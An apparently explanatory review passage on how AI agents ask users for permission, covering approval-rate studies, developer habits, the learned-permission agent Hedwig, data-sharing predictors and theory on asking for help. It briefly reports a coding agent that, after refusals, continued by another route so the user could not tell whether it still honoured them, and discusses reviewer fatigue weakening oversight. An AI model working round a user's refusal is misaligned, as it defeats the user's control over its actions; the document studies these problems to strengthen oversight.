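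The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who judged every action and 46.1% for those whose prompts came from the model.

This comparison favours the groups without rules, because a "never" rule blocked some actions that people would probably have refused. When automatic decisions are counted too, 60% of the excessive actions still went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was not, after a correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

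Yan cannot say why the people with rules were more lenient. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user can knowingly accept an extra step outside the original request. Among people who judged every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Only 35% let it read private messages.

### How programmers decide

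Yan's participants were not programmers and had no real money or data at stake. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which cites Yan's study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents at work how they answer prompts. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% of respondents said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual attention may well be lower.

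They also said they give some prompts more attention than others. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Two-thirds are less likely to approve an action that does not fit the task. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access, while 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

If people do pay more attention to unusual requests, approval of an unusual request to delete files is more informative than approval of a familiar test command. A single approval rate for all commands hides that difference. But in the experiment with planted commands, few testers refused them even though they were clearly dangerous, which suggests that this selective attention has limits.

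Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging a program with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. If a user refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords, the agent might reasonably finish the task without them, or it might look for the same passwords elsewhere, which the user probably also meant to forbid. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

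An agent that uses past approvals to learn when to ask should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who approves the same kind of command 20 times may trust it, or may be tired or short of time. Claude Code distinguishes a single yes from "don't ask again", but a tired user may choose "don't ask again" just to see fewer prompts.

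## Hedwig: a coding agent that learns when to ask

Claude Code stops asking about a command when the user tells it to. Hedwig, a coding agent that a University of Washington team presented in May 2026, instead learns from the user's past responses which actions it still needs to ask about. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years and used coding agents every week. Thirteen worried that subtle bugs would slip through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

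### From one answer to the next question

Hedwig uses a language model to write code, but a separate program decides whether each action the model proposes may go ahead. This program first checks fixed rules, which a developer can write in plain English, such as "never change files in the production settings folder." Hedwig displays its interpretation of each rule, and once the developer confirms it, the program enforces the rule whatever the model proposes.

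If no rule decides what to do with an action, a logistic regression scores it, much as Settles's model scored Usenet posts. Its 13 features include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, how risky that type of change is, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and the language model's reported confidence. In the team's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for the developer to inspect afterwards, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer's answer.

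Hedwig adjusts the weights after every decision the developer makes. The standard update for logistic regression is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,(y - p)\,x$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the list of features, $p$ the score, and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The answer $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial.

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent proposes to change a function that other programs rely on. This type of change has a risk of 2, the developer has denied one similar action, and the other features are 0. The weights are −1 for risk and −1 for earlier denials, and a constant adds 1.5. The total is 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18, so Hedwig asks, and the developer approves. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constant rises to 1.58, the weight for risk to −0.84 and the weight for denials to −0.92. An identical proposal would now score 0.27 and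 go ahead with only a note. A denial would have lowered the score only to 0.17, because the program had already predicted one.

The team trained the regression on made-up decisions before its first use, so it starts with sensible weights. Hedwig then stores separate weights for each project.

Hedwig also saves the developer's written corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. In the demonstration, the language model stopped on its own to ask about a design choice, and the developer picked an option and gave advice. In the next session, Hedwig retrieved the advice for a related task and the model did not ask again. But the program that governs permissions stopped the work three times in each session, so check-ins fell only from four to three.

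### Eleven edits and two simulated developers

To test Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer, who refuses changes to public functions, and a permissive one, who approves almost everything. Hedwig trained on 20 invented decisions from each, replayed three times. It then did two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences given as written instructions, and once with no instructions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve beforehand.

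| System | Developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Code without instructions | Cautious | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None required |
| Claude Code with instructions | Permissive | 0 | None required |

Hedwig's result for the cautious developer is unlikely to be luck, since six random check-ins would include all four required ones less than 5% of the time. Claude Code let through two changes it was instructed to ask about. However, the count leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which do not depend on what an edit contains. With those prompts included, the developer would have had a chance to stop every change.

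The evidence that Hedwig adapts is weaker. It checked in six times with one developer and four times with another, although their habits were nearly opposite. The difference was small partly because Hedwig keeps some checks on structural changes however permissive the developer is. It may not come from the regression, because a fixed rule also reduces check-ins for anyone who has approved at least 90% of past actions, and the test does not separate the two effects. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of prompts, so a typical user would probably meet that condition whether or not they were paying attention.

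In a separate exercise, the learned weight on risky types of change also moved in a puzzling direction, rising for the cautious developer and falling for the permissive one. Shukla and colleagues define a rise as a push towards automatic approval, so the cautious developer's result makes automatic approval more likely for the changes that developer refuses. The table may contain a sign error, or the weight on earlier denials may have absorbed the effect of the refusals.

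The evaluation is a single run with no real developers, and Shukla and colleagues call it illustrative. They propose a laboratory study to measure the burden of interruptions, the effort of checking the agent's work, and whether developers trust the agent to the right degree. Such a study would also have to count the harmful actions that get through, because an agent that never asks causes no interruptions. Planting a few dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, would show whether Hedwig asks about them and whether people then refuse. The study would also need a baseline agent that asks equally often but at random moments, since any benefit might otherwise come simply from asking less.

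*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes testing whether people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If they do not, Hedwig would save time but would not lead people to answer the remaining requests more carefully. The study also found that the freedom developers give their agents varies much more between developers than between kinds of work. A test with many developers would therefore be more informative than one with many tasks and a few developers.

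### Predicting what people would share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train a fictional personal assistant. Participants responded to imaginary requests by deciding whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

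A language model then predicted each participant's decisions from their earlier answers and a short description of the participant. A second program supplied suggestions based on people who had answered similarly. Over 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, the predictions were 85.1% accurate. People allowed sharing in 69.3% of these cases, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. Without any earlier answers, the model was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%. A history of one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

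The model also outputs a confidence score, so the assistant can leave uncertain requests to the user. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, the predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant would decide 259, with about 15 mistakes, and ask the user about the other 741.

Even this may be optimistic, because Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose one of these for about 45% of requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, so the test left out the decisions they were least willing to make permanent.

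The model was least accurate for some of the most sensitive data. It was right about hobbies every time but about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share details that people would have shared, which is a safer mistake than sharing too much. But even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would share some data unnecessarily, because participants shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed that a task needed it.

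Researchers had tried a similar method on phones years earlier. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, collected privacy decisions from 131 Android users. After 12 questions per person, their classifier predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly. Android's method, which asked once for each combination of app and data type and reused the answer, would have been right about 85% of the time.

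### What a question is worth

The permission predictors resemble stream-based active learning, since they refer a request to the user when they cannot predict the answer and can learn from the reply. Hedwig's regression instead triggers a question only when it predicts a refusal. An action that scores 0.5, the most uncertain score, goes ahead with a note. The language model can also stop to ask when it is unsure.

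A permission question can also prevent harm, so its value depends on the stakes as well as on what the program learns. Let $p$ be the probability that the developer really wants the action, $L$ the cost of an unwanted action, $c$ the cost of a question, and $r$ the chance that the question stops an unwanted action. Leaving the learning aside, the program should ask if

$$r\,(1 - p)\,L > c$$

If the developer is perfectly attentive, $r$ is 1. In that case, asking only when $p$ is below 0.20 makes sense if a question is 80% as bad as an unwanted action. That might be true when the action is renaming a variable, but not when it is deleting a database. If the unwanted action is 1,000 times as bad as the question, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. Shukla and colleagues estimate that a needless check-in wastes two seconds and consider a missed one worse, which is hard to reconcile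 with such a low threshold. Hedwig's risk features and fixed rules partly compensate, but it does not yet take into account whether a change can be undone.

Careless answers also reduce the benefit of asking in this formula. If $r$ is only 0.136, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, a question prevents less than a seventh of the harm it could.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that they know of no active learning results that account for irreversible harm. Most learning theory evaluates a program by its average error, so a bad mistake early on matters little in the long run. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together each step's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

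They proved that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its human mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less over time if the mentor's choices follow a learnable pattern and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this approach with an agent that asks when a situation is unlike any it has met before. Hedwig has no such test, so a small edit of a completely new kind could score highly because it is small and the language model is confident.

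These guarantees show only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, and they assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed. A developer who reads the first ten prompts and then approves the next 50 without reading them violates that assumption, and doing nearly as well as such a mentor is of little use.

### Answers that never arrive

When Hedwig lets an action go ahead without asking, it does not find out what the developer would have said. Theorists call this apple tasting, which *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) defines as feedback where the learner sees the true label after one of its two possible predictions and nothing after the other. An inspector who tastes only the apples that look bad will never discover a bad one that looks good. Developers can object afterwards if they read Hedwig's notes, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged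 or audited what their agents did.

As a result, careless approvals do more lasting damage than careless refusals. After a mistaken refusal, Hedwig keeps asking, so later approvals can correct the score. A mistaken approval can lift the score above the threshold, and Hedwig may then ask no further question that would reveal the mistake.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* also offers an argument for asking less. It simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then gets worse with each further one. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The lowest share, 42%, came from asking about 64% of actions. This result follows from the fatigue that the simulation assumes, and the exact figures are weak evidence about real people. The paper also reports moderate agreement about risk among reviewers, but those reviewers were language models playing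 three roles.

### Spot checks, fixed rules and expiry dates

A program can recover the missing answers by asking about some actions at random, even when it expects approval. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses this method for a program that learns from a rule of thumb and from an expert who takes more effort to consult. The program normally consults the expert only when it predicts that the expert will disagree with the rule, but it also asks about some of the other cases at random. It chooses these random cases separately for each kind of action, so that they include rare actions as well as common ones.

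Wijesekera and colleagues collected their data in a similar way. Once a day, each phone asked its user about a randomly selected request. Frequent requests were more likely to be selected, because they would annoy people most if the phone always asked. For an agent that can delete files, rare actions may matter more. Spot checks are also unlikely to catch rare dangers. If one in 1,000 automatic approvals is dangerous and the program checks one in 20, it will check a dangerous action about once in every 20,000 approvals. Spot checks are therefore better for learning a user's ordinary preferences than for preventing disasters.

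Fixed rules are better for irreversible actions. The platform in *PegasusAI Studio* asks for approval before submitting a workflow even when the scientist has turned off prompts for routine commands. It also protects most of the home directory because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. Careless approvals cannot weaken these rules, and the program still gets answers about the actions they cover. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action is reversible, and that irreversible actions could require extra confirmation.

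But somebody has to foresee the danger, and the program has to recognise it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that sorts tools by what they do, so that a user's rule about deletion covers every tool that deletes. For 100 new tools, its label for the main action matched people's labels 90% of the time. If it mislabels a deletion tool, the rule may not apply to that tool. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, and both Hedwig's score for a single action and a simple rule may miss this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

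Permissions can also expire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible work and, where more is at stake, access that lasts only as long as the task. Each expiry makes the program ask again, which restores some of the missing answers and adds a predictable number of questions. For example, 40 permissions that each lasted 20 working days would add two questions a day. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them automatically or let them expire.

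Developers can withdraw trust on one topic, such as changes to public functions, and Hedwig then asks about every such change regardless of past approvals. Shukla and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to recent decisions than to older ones. Both methods help when a user's preferences have changed, but they help less with carelessness, since someone who approves prompts out of habit will probably renew permissions out of habit too.
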